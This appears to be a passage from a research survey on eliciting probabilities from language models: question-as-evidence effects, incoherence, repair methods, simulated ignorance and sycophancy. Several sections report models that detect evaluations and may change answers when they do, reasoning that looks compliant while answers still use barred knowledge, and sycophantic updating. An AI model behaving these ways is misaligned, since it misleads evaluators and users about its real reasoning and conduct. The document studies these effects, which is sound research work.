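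Consistent answers within a chat can be a sign that the model is not updating on the questions. Bob's answers to the three ticket holders added up to 136% even though he remembered the earlier ones. If two opposite questions also carry evidence, a model that updates properly may change its estimate between them. Answers that always add up to 100% would then suggest that the model either ignored the evidence in the second question or made its second answer fit its first.

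The stock-return experiment avoids part of this problem. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model could read every question before answering any, so it could have worked out a single distribution and taken all 14 answers from it. It could also have written down 14 guesses and adjusted them until they agreed.

Asking about an event and its complement in the same prompt reduced incoherence, but asking together about events with a weaker logical connection increased it. The model therefore seems able to produce a coherent distribution when the questions make the need for one obvious. This doesn't show that it uses the same distribution when it gets only one of the questions.

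### What the model's unconditional belief could still mean

If beliefs belong to conversations, "the model's unconditional belief" might refer to an average of the beliefs across conversations. Someone then has to choose which conversations to include and how much weight to give each.

Suppose the system that monitors water mains reports a probability of 17% when a worried engineer asks and 2% during a scheduled check. Its average answer is 15.5% if engineers send nine-tenths of the queries and 3.5% if nine-tenths are scheduled. The network and the pipe are the same in both cases, but the supposed belief is more than four times as high when engineers send most of the queries.

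An average can also be incoherent when every conversation in it is coherent. Suppose a model gives a 17% chance of a leak and an 83% chance of soundness when people are worried, and 2% and 98% during routine checks. If nine-tenths of the people who ask "Is it leaking?" are worried, the average answer to that question is 15.5%. If nine-tenths of the people who ask "Is it sound?" are doing routine checks, the average answer is 96.5%. The two averages add up to 112%. To avoid this, a researcher has to give each kind of conversation the same weight for both questions.

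The method of averaging matters too. If one conversation gives 1% and another gives 50%, their ordinary average is 25.5%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 9%. The ordinary average is suitable if the conversations stand for different possibilities, one of which is true, while averaging log odds is more natural if errors raise or lower the odds by some factor.

It is also unclear which contexts belong in the average. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the person asking added "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Leaving out such conversations seems reasonable, since the person admits to knowing little about forecasting. But a rule that excludes every hunch would also exclude an engineer's hunch about a pipe, which may be good evidence.

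Of the possible averages, the best candidate for the unconditional credence weights each case by how often it comes up. For the water mains, weighting the 17% (an engineer asks) and the 1.5% (nobody asks) this way gives 2%. The shares of different questions in the system's log can't serve as the weights, because the log has no entries for mains that nobody asked about. To get the 1.5%, the utility could run a scheduled query that tells the system no engineer has asked. The average is correct only if the system uses the evidence correctly in both cases.

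An unconditional credence could belong to a conversation, though, rather than to the trained model. The model has no credence about a particular main until someone gives it the records. A conversation that contains the records but no question about the main is a better candidate, because it includes all the system's information about the main except the fact that somebody asked. That conversation may not yet contain a number, but a researcher can copy it before any question arrives, then give one copy the engineer's question and another a scheduled question. Both copies start from the same history, and neither can adjust its answer to match the other's.

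## Whether answers about separate outcomes add up to one distribution

A researcher can copy a conversation and ask each copy about a different outcome. Suppose three companies have bid for a contract, exactly one will win it, and the researcher asks a separate copy how likely each company is to win. The oracle's three answers can form a probability distribution over the winner only if they add up to 1. When researchers ask real systems about outcomes one at a time, the answers often add up to more or less than 1.

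### Three labels, one question each

Jev, a closed model from the company TypeSafe, answers questions with probabilities instead of text. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested it on 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 of them, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another (entailment), contradicts it or leaves it open. In the other 60, the task is to decide whether passages from a medical study support a yes, a no or neither.

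The researchers asked ten questions about each item. For each of the three labels, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They also asked which label applies. In every question, they repeated the definitions and stated that exactly one label is right. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and read the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next token.

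Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's added up to 0.71 on average, and to less than 1 on 132 items. Random noise can't explain Jev's excess, because its answer to a repeated question moved by only 0.012 on average, and noise would push some totals down as well as up.

The other questions help narrow down the cause. Exactly one of three labels applies, so coherent answers must average 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for the other two forms, whichever labels are right.

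| Average probability of "yes" | Coherent | Jev | Qwen, token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it this label? | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Is it not this label? | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Is it one of the other two? | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 | not asked |

### What could push the total above 1

If Jev treats a question about a label as a sign that the label applies, L is above 1 and the answers will add up to more than 1, as Bob's did in the lottery. With three equally likely labels, an L of 1.23 is enough for a total of 1.14. If the model is 90% sure of one label and splits the rest evenly between the other two, L has to be about 2 for the same total.

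But if asking about a statement is a sign that it is true, Jev should also give more than 2/3 to "one of the other two", and it gives less. The explanation then works only if L is above 1 for single labels and below 1 for pairs, and there is no obvious reason why askers would behave that way.

Li and colleagues also sent Jev all ten questions about an item in one request, in shuffled order. Questions about every label, each asked both ways, don't single out any label, so an oracle that treated the questions as evidence should return to about 1/3 on average. For that to happen, the single-label answers would have to fall by an average of 0.047. Jev's answers moved by 0.0116 on average, about as much as when the researchers repeated identical requests. This counts against the evidence explanation for Jev, but not conclusively, because Jev's design is not public and its software might process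 each question separately.

A tendency to say yes would also raise the total above 1. But it should raise the answers to all three forms of question, and Jev's answers are too high only for single labels.

People make similar errors. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Li and colleagues take three predictions from it. The first is that the probabilities given to a statement and its negation add up to about 1. The second is that those given to three or more exhaustive possibilities add up to more than 1. The third is that spelling out the parts of an event raises the probability it is given (the unpacking effect). For example, a traveler may think a delay more likely when the question lists bad weather,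 a mechanical fault and a late crew as possible causes.

Jev fits the second prediction and comes fairly close to the first, missing by 0.064 on average, but it fails the third. The phrase "one of the other two" unpacks "not this label", yet Jev gave the unpacked phrase a probability 0.05 lower, and Qwen's token probability for it was 0.06 lower. So the unpacking effect does not explain the excess.

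A pull toward one half fits better. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found human-like errors in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA 2 models, all long since superseded. They suggested that a model of human judgment called the Bayesian sampler might explain them. In this model, a person imagines N cases and counts those in which the event happens, then adds β made-up cases in which it happens and β in which it does not. If p is the underlying probability,

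average answer = (N × p + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 5 and β = 1, a probability of 1/3 becomes 0.38 and a probability of 2/3 becomes 0.62, which match Jev's averages for single labels and for pairs. Three answers of 0.38 add up to 1.14. The match is notable because only the ratio of N to β can be adjusted, and one value of it fits both averages.

The fit is not perfect. The same pull should lower Jev's answers about negated labels to 0.62, but they average 0.67, so something about the word "not" would have to offset it. The pull would also keep every answer between 0.14 and 0.86, but Jev occasionally answers 0.01 or 0.99, so it would have to weaken as Jev becomes surer.

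### What could push the total below 1

None of these explanations accounts for Qwen's total of 0.71. A habit of answering yes and a pull toward one half would both raise the total. Updating on the questions could lower it to 0.71 if the labels were equally likely and L were about 0.62 for each. But when Li and colleagues asked the same model to write out its probabilities, the three single-label answers added up to about 1.03. Only the instruction about how to answer had changed, so evidence in the questions can't explain the difference between the two totals.

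The token probabilities seem to be biased toward "no". In 196 of 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, "no" was more probable than "yes" for both, while "yes" was more probable for both in only 4. On average, the model gave "the label is entailment" a probability of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" 0.42, which add up to 0.53 instead of 1.

The stated total of 1.03 is close to 1 only because it combines an average of about 0.91 on the sentence pairs with 1.22 on the medical items. Errors can cancel out in a total, and when they don't, the total alone isn't enough to identify their cause.

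### Why rescaling does not recover the distribution

The simplest repair is to divide each answer by the total. Suppose the oracle's unconditional credences that companies A, B and C will win the contract are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. People ask about A and B as a matter of routine, so L is 1 for both. They rarely ask about C unless they have heard something, so its L is 4. The oracle correctly updates on each question and answers 0.5, 0.3 and

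4 × 0.2 / (4 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5

The answers add up to 1.3, and dividing by 1.3 gives 0.38, 0.23 and 0.38. Company C is less than half as likely to win as A, but the rescaled answers give them the same probability. Rescaling also makes the answers for A and B wrong, since they already equaled the unconditional credences.

Rescaling can fail even when L is the same for every outcome. If L is 4 for all three companies, the oracle's answers are 0.80, 0.63 and 0.50, which rescale to 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. The rescaled distribution is too flat because multiplying the odds by 4 raises a small probability by a larger factor than it raises a large one. The problem disappears if every outcome is equally likely, and is negligible if every outcome is rare, as in a large lottery.

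When L is the same for every outcome, a better method is to find the value of L that makes the probabilities add up to 1 after the asker divides the odds of every answer by it. In this example only 4 works, and it gives back 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If L varies between outcomes, the asker has three unknown values and only one total to find them from. The answers can also add up to 1 even when some of them are wrong. If L is 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 2.3 for C, the oracle answers 0.33, 0.30 and 0.37, which puts the companies in the wrong order.

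Rescaling did not help with Jev either. Its yes-or-no probability for a label differed from its multiple-choice probability for the same label by an average of 0.091 before Li and colleagues rescaled the yes-or-no answers to add up to 1, and by 0.096 afterward.

### Asking about every outcome at once

An asker can instead name all three companies in one question and ask for a probability for each. The three numbers are then conditional on the same evidence, so a coherent oracle's answers add up to 1 whatever its reasons for updating. Jev's multiple-choice probabilities always add up to 1. GPT-OSS-120B's answers were almost coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put all their stock questions in one prompt.

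The resulting distribution may differ from the unconditional one. If people usually ask who will win only after hearing a rumor about C, the oracle should move some probability to C, though the total will still be 1. As with the bank forecasts, asking on a fixed schedule would remove this effect.

The answers also depend on how the asker divides up the outcomes. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, gave Jev 2,500 short texts to classify, most of them requests to a digital assistant. One question offered a few broad categories, and another offered all the specific labels within them. The probabilities for each question added up to 1, but the probability Jev gave a broad category often differed from the total it gave the labels inside it.

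Joy measured the gap by total variation, the share of probability that would have to move between categories to turn one distribution into the other. Across three datasets, the average gap between the answers to the two questions ranged from 22% to 35%.

One text was a request for help paying an electricity bill. Given the specific labels, Jev put all its probability on "pay bill". Given the broad categories, it assigned the highest probability to "utility" and none to "banking", the category that contains "pay bill". Joy also combined the answers in stages, multiplying each category's probability by the label's probability within that category. On the dataset that includes this request, the staged method was right 68% of the time, compared with 91% for the direct question.

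This is partly because the names are ambiguous, since "utility" naturally describes an electricity bill. Laya, a smaller model that Joy tested in the same way, did better with the staged method (44% versus 23%), so neither way of dividing the outcomes is best for every system.

Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, removed the ambiguity by merging options explicitly. They tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. When asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, the smallest model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98. When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into a single option, the model gave that option only 0.31, even though it covered more possibilities.

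This model gave 3,427 merged options an average of 11.5 percentage points less probability than the total it had given their parts. The probability it gave a merged option was closer to the average of the parts than to their sum. Noh and colleagues chose the merges at random without looking at the right answers, so the grouping gave no evidence about which answer was right. Someone using such a model to reconstruct a distribution would get different results depending on which outcomes they combined.

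### Moving the answers to the nearest coherent set

Another repair, called projection, keeps the questions the same and changes the answers as little as possible to make them coherent. If the change is measured by the sum of squared differences, the answers of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5 about the three companies become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Each falls by 0.1 because the method treats every answer as equally likely to be wrong.

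Projection never increases the total squared distance from the true probabilities, as long as those are coherent. In this example the distance falls from 0.09 to 0.06. An individual answer can still get worse, because the guarantee covers only the total. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% at 0.40, and of winning by at least 5% at 0.50. Winning by at least 5% can't be more likely than winning by at least 1%, so projection changes both forecasts to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, projection moves the first forecast away from its correct value.

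Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tried a similar repair in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). It generated related questions and replaced the model's forecasts with the coherent ones that a trader would use to profit from their inconsistencies. They measured incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and counted a violation when it was at least as bad as giving two opposite outcomes a total of 110%. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of their checks on an event and its negation.

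They tried this on GPT-4o mini, where it reduced the kinds of incoherence it targeted but did not reliably reduce other kinds or improve accuracy. Yet when they compared different forecasters, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. Good forecasters may be coherent because they understand the events better. If so, adjusting a weak forecaster's numbers would not give it that understanding. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks without understanding the events, by giving every event a probability of 50%.

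### Training for coherence

Noh and colleagues tried to change the model itself with CORE, a training method that presents each question in several versions, with the options reordered, merged, split, dropped or added to. For every version that keeps all the original options, CORE trains the model to match the same target distribution, with the probabilities of merged options added together. The target is 70% the model's answer to the original question before this training and 30% the correct answer, slightly softened. For a question like the one about the guitar, the merged option would have a target probability of about 0.98.

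On the smallest model, CORE reduced the average total variation between versions from 14.8 to 5.8 points. The best alternative trained on the same versions reduced it to 9.4. CORE also raised accuracy from 60.8% to 67.1%. Ordinary training on the correct answers raised it almost as much, to 66.6%, but increased the variation to 19.3 points. The model's average confidence in its top answer barely changed under CORE, so it did not become coherent just by spreading its probability more evenly.

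CORE treats the untrained model's answer to the original question as the one that answers to other versions should match. The original question is special only because it comes from a benchmark. If its wording biases the answer, CORE trains the model to reproduce most of that bias in every version. Similarly, a model that treats the original question as evidence and updates on it would learn to give its updated distribution however the asker groups the options. Its answers would then be coherent, but the asker still could not get the unconditional distribution from them.

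### Using the reasons behind each forecast

In the election example, the two numbers alone don't show which one to change. Yuan and colleagues therefore also use the reasons for each forecast. Claude Opus 4.7 first writes related questions, such as the event's negation, the other outcomes in a partition, and stricter or looser versions. GPT-5.1 searches the web and makes a separate forecast for each question, with written reasons. A smaller Qwen model then reads all the forecasts and their reasons, and revises each probability. Its training gives roughly equal weight to accuracy, coherence and closeness to the original forecasts.

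The researchers tested the method on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). They also measured how far the sums of probabilities that should add up to 1 were from 1. Negative changes in this table are improvements.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in partition error |
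|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 reconciles the numbers without the reasons | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model, related questions without reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| Trained model, ten forecasts of the same question with reasons | −8.9% | −58% |
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |

GPT-5.1 easily reconciled the numbers to satisfy every constraint, but its forecasts became less accurate. The reasons mattered much more to accuracy than coherence did, since removing them reduced the improvement in Brier score from 9.3% to 2.7%.

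Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from reading several sets of reasons rather than from comparing different outcomes. The trained model did almost as well when it read ten forecasts of the same question, and the difference between 8.9% and 9.3% could easily be chance. Removing the reward for coherence did not hurt accuracy either. The related questions and the reward for coherence seem to make the forecasts consistent with one another.

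The method needs someone to supply the logical relations between the questions, and it takes a lot of computation for large sets. The groups in the test had about seven questions each. Suppose the oracle moves company C from 0.2 to 0.5 because somebody asked about C. The second model can take that into account only if the oracle writes it down as a reason. If the oracle gives only C's finances and past contracts as its reasons, the second model cannot tell how much of the 0.5 came from the question.

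## Whether a model can set aside what a question tells it

Models sometimes write down how much a question changed their estimate. In 2026, a user published a conversation in which they had asked Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, how likely it was that the conversation was an evaluation and not ordinary use. The model started from a prior of 5% to 10%, because evaluations are a small part of Claude Code's traffic, and answered about 35%.

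The model listed the question itself as the strongest sign of an evaluation, since ordinary users rarely ask it. The user had also requested "priors and likelihoods", as a researcher would, and had not brought any programming work. The main evidence against an evaluation was a set of files about the user's past projects, which a tester would have had to fake.

These figures give a rough value for L. The model also gave 55% as the answer it would have reported without such files. Going from 10% to 55% multiplies the odds by 11, and going from 5% to 55% multiplies them by 23. According to the model's answer, that increase came from the question and the way it arrived. If the same question had come after 20 turns of debugging, the model's figure would have been about 10%.

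The user then asked the model to consider that testers send prompts like this thousands of times. The model replied that the number of such prompts alone would make an evaluation 99.9% likely, but that testers rarely add months of project files, and it raised its estimate from 35% to 45%. It explained that it had neglected how common these prompts are in testing. But the increase could also have come from the user's invitation to admit that 35% was too low or too high, or from the new questions, which sounded even more like an evaluation than the original one.

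The written reasons may not be what produced the numbers. The model checked its 35% by starting from 55% and subtracting the same 20 points it had added for the missing files. It judged the result consistent, but the check would have worked for any starting number. *BeliefScope* (2026) warns that a model can justify an answer by the evidence even when something else helped cause it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two prompts. The reasoning behind the opposite answers was 96% as similar to each other as the reasoning behind matching answers. This is also only one transcript, and another copy of the model might have said 20% or 60%.

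### When the event is the conversation itself

A water main exists before anyone asks about it, so a system can have a credence about it that doesn't take the question into account. But a conversation that opens with the user asking whether it is an evaluation would not exist without that question. If the system sets the question aside, it has no particular conversation to assign a probability to, and can only estimate what share of some class of conversations are evaluations.

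Suppose Claude Code has 100,000 sessions, of which 7,000 are evaluations, and that 70 of the evaluations and 130 of the ordinary sessions open with this question. Then 7% of all sessions are evaluations, as are 35% of the sessions that open with the question. Among sessions on computers with months of saved work, the rate might be 1%. Each figure is right for its own class, and asking for an "unconditional" probability does not specify which one to report.

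Asking on a schedule works for the mains but fails here. If researchers insert the question into sessions at random, every session that gets it becomes a test. Recognizing the test can also change the model's other answers, which is a problem for calibration checks.

### Pretending not to know

Most events don't depend on the conversation in this way, so a user can ask for the probability "before I asked". That works only if the model can answer as if it lacked information it has. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could set aside knowledge of how events turned out, which is much stronger information than a question provides.

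Researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before any model's training data ended, so the models had probably seen them. The answers to the other 276 became known after all nine models' training data ended. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. A model that could do this would forecast both sets equally well.

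The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets. Human forecasters scored about the same on both sets (0.232 and 0.243), so a difference in difficulty explains little of the gap. Questions from the last three months of 2024 provide another check. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136 on them. GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have seen.

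Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference. The three models specially trained to reason did worse than the other six, with a remaining gap of 0.086 against 0.064 when they answered directly, and 0.097 against 0.067 when they reasoned first. Yet 98.8% of their written reasoning mentioned nothing after the cutoff date, so someone who read it would have thought the instruction had worked. Li and colleagues suspect that training rewards these models both for correct answers and for reasoning that looks compliant, but they did not test this explanation.

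The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about elections and wars.

Reasoning seems to help on a related task. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models to imagine that their knowledge ended at an earlier date, then asked them questions with two possible answers. For example, a model with an imagined cutoff of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them. Three non-reasoning models succeeded on only about 19% of indirect questions like this, compared with about 82% of questions directly about the fact they had to forget. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% of the indirect questions, and OpenAI's o3 on about half.

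A reasoning model can work out that the pandemic came after 2018 and leave it out. A vague sense that an event happened is harder to leave out, and it can raise a forecast from 60% to 80% even when the model can't name a fact behind it. That may be why reasoning helped with the Olympics question but not with Metaculus forecasts. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) also got better results on questions like the Olympics one by adding a recall step to the prompt.

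### From a known outcome to a question

The 52% is a share of a difference in Brier scores, and an outcome is far stronger evidence than a question, so the figure does not estimate how much of a question's influence would remain. If an instruction removed half of the evidence in the engineer's question, measured in log odds, L would fall from 10 to about 3.2. The system would then report 6%, compared with 17% if it used all of the evidence and 2% if it used none. But there is no reason to expect the share to be the same for questions as for outcomes.

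Another difference is that the Metaculus outcomes were somewhere in the models' weights, mixed with everything else they had learned, while a question is in the prompt, where the model can identify exactly what it has to ignore.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested something closer to this, with newer models. The prompts described 90 everyday situations, disclosed what happened next, and told the model to set the outcome aside and predict it from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome slightly lower probabilities on average than when they had not seen it. Allowing for sampling error, the difference was at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model and setting. So these models can apparently discount something in the prompt, and may discount it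 too much.

But an average near zero can hide large errors in individual answers. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve someone's loan. One version of each prompt left out the person's race and gender, so the researchers knew what the model would say without that information. Other versions included it, and some of these also told the model to estimate what it would have decided if it didn't know.

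The instruction partly reduced the average effect of race and gender but moved individual answers further from the ones the models gave without that information. For GPT-4.1, the typical error in the odds of "yes" grew from a factor of about 47 to about 10,000. The odds can be this extreme because token probabilities are often close to 0 or 1. The models did little better when the researchers showed them the shortened prompt and told them to imagine they had never seen the full one.

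Letting the model send the shortened prompt to a fresh copy of itself did work. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer. But when instructed to imagine not knowing, GPT-4.1 used the copy in only 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%.

The water utility's system could likewise send a main's records to a fresh copy as a routine check, without mentioning the engineer or the damp road. This is more promising than asking the system to imagine that nobody had asked, but someone still has to decide which details of the original message to remove.

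### Justified and excessive updates on what an asker suggests

An asker may also give an opinion. If an engineer writes "I think this main is leaking", the system should raise its probability of a leak, because engineers know about pipes, but it should not raise that probability further to please her. These two reasons for agreeing are hard to separate because both move the answer in the same direction.

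In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from other effects of mentioning an expected outcome. They compared three prompts. The first gave the evidence about a case and asked for a probability. The second added that a third party expected a certain outcome, and the third added instead that the user expected it. They attribute any difference between the answers to the last two prompts to sycophancy. The questions included how a negotiation would end and whether an action was moral.

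For GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion multiplied the odds by about 1.4, and attributing the opinion to the user multiplied them by a further 1.08. A probability of 50% would therefore rise to 58% if a third party held the opinion and to 60% if the user did, so most of the change comes from the opinion itself. Attributing the opinion to the user had about the same small additional effect for Claude Haiku 4.5. For the smallest Llama model, the opinion had almost no effect when attributed to a third party but roughly tripled the odds when attributed to the user. These are all small or old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

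The comparison assumes that a user knows no more than the third party. That seems fair when the third party is a random first name and the user is equally anonymous. The assumption would be wrong for the water mains, where the engineer has seen the road and deserves more weight than a stranger. The comparison also doesn't show whether 1.4 was the right factor for the third party.

Atwell and colleagues have another measure that might answer this. They ask a model for each probability in Bayes' rule, calculate the answer these imply, and measure how far the model's stated answer is from it. Adding the user's opinion increased GPT-4o mini's error by 0.097 when the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and reduced it by 0.104 when the model had underreacted. But because the implied answer takes account of the evidence and not the opinion, even a sensible response to the opinion counts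 as an error.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) avoids this by using questions with known answers. The user pushes the model towards the right answer when it was wrong, and towards a wrong answer when it was right. A model that changes its answer equally often in both cases is responding to pressure. This test works well for facts but less well for probabilities, because the model and the user may both give estimates that aren't clearly wrong.

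The wording can also indicate how the asker knows something. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (October 2026), Jhang gave models a situation and a new sentence that made some conclusion more or less likely. The prompt introduced the sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Hearsay is weaker evidence, so its L should be closer to 1 and the answer should move less. In 13 of 15 model setups, the answer moved 2 to 9 percentage points less for hearsay than for the plain statement. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol moved by 25 points for the plain statement and by 20 for the hearsay.

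Hearsay also made some models move in the wrong direction more often. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of such moves rose from 9.2% to 11.7%. Trusting a source less should shrink a movement without reversing it, unless the model thinks the speaker is usually wrong. Some of the extra reversals could be noise, because random variation reverses small movements more easily than large ones. Jhang does not say whether the models discounted hearsay by the right amount, since the sentences come with a known direction but no correct probability.

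Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, used a game that does have a correct probability. One urn holds mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, and the model has to judge which urn the chips are coming from. Another participant draws a chip and reports its color, and the model must decide how reliable the report is. If a share p of the red urn's chips are red, the blue urn has the same share of blue chips, and the participant tells the truth with probability q, then for a report of red

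L = (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)) / ((1 − p)q + p(1 − q))

If p is 0.75 and q is 0.8, L is about 1.86, so the report should raise the probability of the red urn from 50% to 65%. If q is 0.5, L is 1 and the report should leave the probability at 50%.

The researchers changed only the description of the participant. In the most extreme setup, the model treated the report as worthless 46% of the time when it came from a Black participant and 9% of the time when it came from a white one, often explaining that it was being impartial. Telling models that the description was irrelevant made things worse, because they then ignored most reports, even those from participants with no description. Similarly, a model told to ignore why a user is asking might also ignore the pressure reading in her message.

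Feedback worked better than instructions. When the models played 12 rounds and learned after each one whether the report had been true, the difference in trust between Black and white participants with identical records fell below 0.02 in four of five setups. A system that finds out which mains leak might similarly learn the right L for engineers' questions.

### A direct test

In all these experiments the model receives an outcome, an opinion or a report. No published experiment seems to have kept the event the same and varied only the stated reason for asking about it.

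In his work on multi-estimate elicitation, Jhang showed models a number before asking them to estimate a quantity. The prompt attributed the number either to an unrelated random number generator or to a reliable source. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly responded to the random numbers, while the small Qwen3-8B moved its estimates about 95% as far as the numbers moved on a logarithmic scale. The stronger models can therefore tell a random source from an informed one when the source supplies a number. A question gives the model no such number, so it has to infer what the asker knows from the fact that she asked.

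*Beyond Skepticism* (2026) compares how much a model revises a translation when a teacher deliberately corrects it with how much the model revises when it sees the teacher's version by accident. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) studies what people and models infer from a "why" question, but tells participants to assume that the asker knows the same things they do. A test of updating on the question would have to vary what the asker knows.

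Models can get this wrong. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) rewrote the Monty Hall puzzle so that the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a special sheep, which the contestant wants. The host cannot tell the two sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another at random from those that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary one. The host had to reveal it if the contestant picked the special sheep, but would have done so only half the time if the contestant picked the car. The special sheep is therefore behind the contestant's door with probability 2/3, and the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching, which is the answer to the famous version.

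A direct test could use 100 sealed boxes, 20 of which contain a coin. Each prompt would include these numbers and how the asker chose a box, then end with the same question: "How likely is it that box 37 contains a coin?"

| How the asker chose box 37 | L | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drew its number from a hat | 1 | 20% |
| Picked it without looking inside any box | 1 | 20% |
| Looked inside them all, and asks about 30% of boxes with a coin and 10% of empty ones | 3 | 43% |
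| Looked inside them all, and asks about 10% of boxes with a coin and 30% of empty ones | 1/3 | 8% |

A model that says 20% for the hat and 30% for the person who hasn't looked is treating that person's interest as evidence, which it can't be. The last row tests whether a model raises its answer whenever the asker knows something. The experimenter should repeat each prompt many times, starting a new conversation each time. If answers vary by 10 percentage points, as stated probabilities did for Yamin and colleagues, about 400 answers per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points.

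An experimenter can use the same boxes to test whether a model can set aside the evidence in a question. The asker has still looked inside, but the experimenter asks for the probability that leaves out how the asker chose the box. The correct answer is 20% in every row. If a model gives 43% for the plain question and 20% for this one, it can both use the evidence and remove it. If it gives 43% and then 30%, it has removed about half of the evidence, measured in log odds. If it gives 20% for both, it may never have updated on the asker's choice, so the result doesn't show that it can set that evidence aside.

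Strong models may treat the boxes as a textbook exercise and respond differently when a banker asks about a merger, so the experimenter could repeat the test with realistic events. The asker might be working through an alphabetical list of companies, or be a student who picked two airlines for an essay, or be a lawyer who has seen the airlines' correspondence. There is no correct probability for the merger, but the experimenter can ask separate copies of the model how likely the lawyer would be to ask if the merger were going ahead, and how likely if it were not. Dividing the first answer by the second gives the model's own L. If L is 3 and the lawyer's question does not change the model's probability for the merger, the model is failing to use evidence that it recognizes. If the student's question changes that probability as much as the lawyer's does, the model is probably reacting to the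 mention of a merger rather than to what the asker knows.

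## Whether reading a model's internals avoids the effect of the prompt

If a language model can't reliably keep a question from affecting the probability it reports, researchers might try to read its belief from the network rather than from what it writes. They can look at the token probabilities behind an answer, or at the activations that produce those probabilities. Both depend on the text the network has processed so far, so the prompt can still affect the reading. But researchers can read activations before the network processes the question, when there is no answer to read yet.

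### Token probabilities depend on the preceding text

A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it:

P(token n | tokens 1 to n − 1)

This number does not exist without some preceding text. An empty prompt still sets a condition, because the network then predicts how a document or conversation begins. Chat models rarely get an empty prompt, because their software adds markers that show who is speaking and sometimes its own instructions. By default, Qwen2.5's software adds a statement that the model is Qwen, a helpful assistant.

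Another problem with an empty prompt is that the network's probabilities would reflect what people write about mains, which is a poor guide to how many leak. A network is very unlikely to begin a text with "Main 4,217 is leaking", but it may be even less likely to begin with "Main 4,217 is sound", since people mostly write about pipes when something is wrong with them.

### A credence from assent and dissent

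Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to turn token probabilities into a credence. For any claim p, the researcher gives the model the question "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to yes, such as "sure" or "I couldn't agree more". This total is the assent. The dissent is the total for replies that amount to no. Then

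credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

Suppose the assent is 0.12, the dissent is 0.48, and the remaining 0.40 goes to replies such as "I can't assess that". The credence is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.48), or 0.2. Without the division, evasive replies would make every credence too low.

The formula measures strength of belief only if the model has beliefs, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that learning to predict ordinary text does not produce them. Their reason is that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas a state inside a text predictor is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. They think further training for truthful answers can turn such states into beliefs. The model must also answer sincerely, because a lying model would assent to claims it does not believe. Hofweber and colleagues therefore say their definition covers only "revealed belief".

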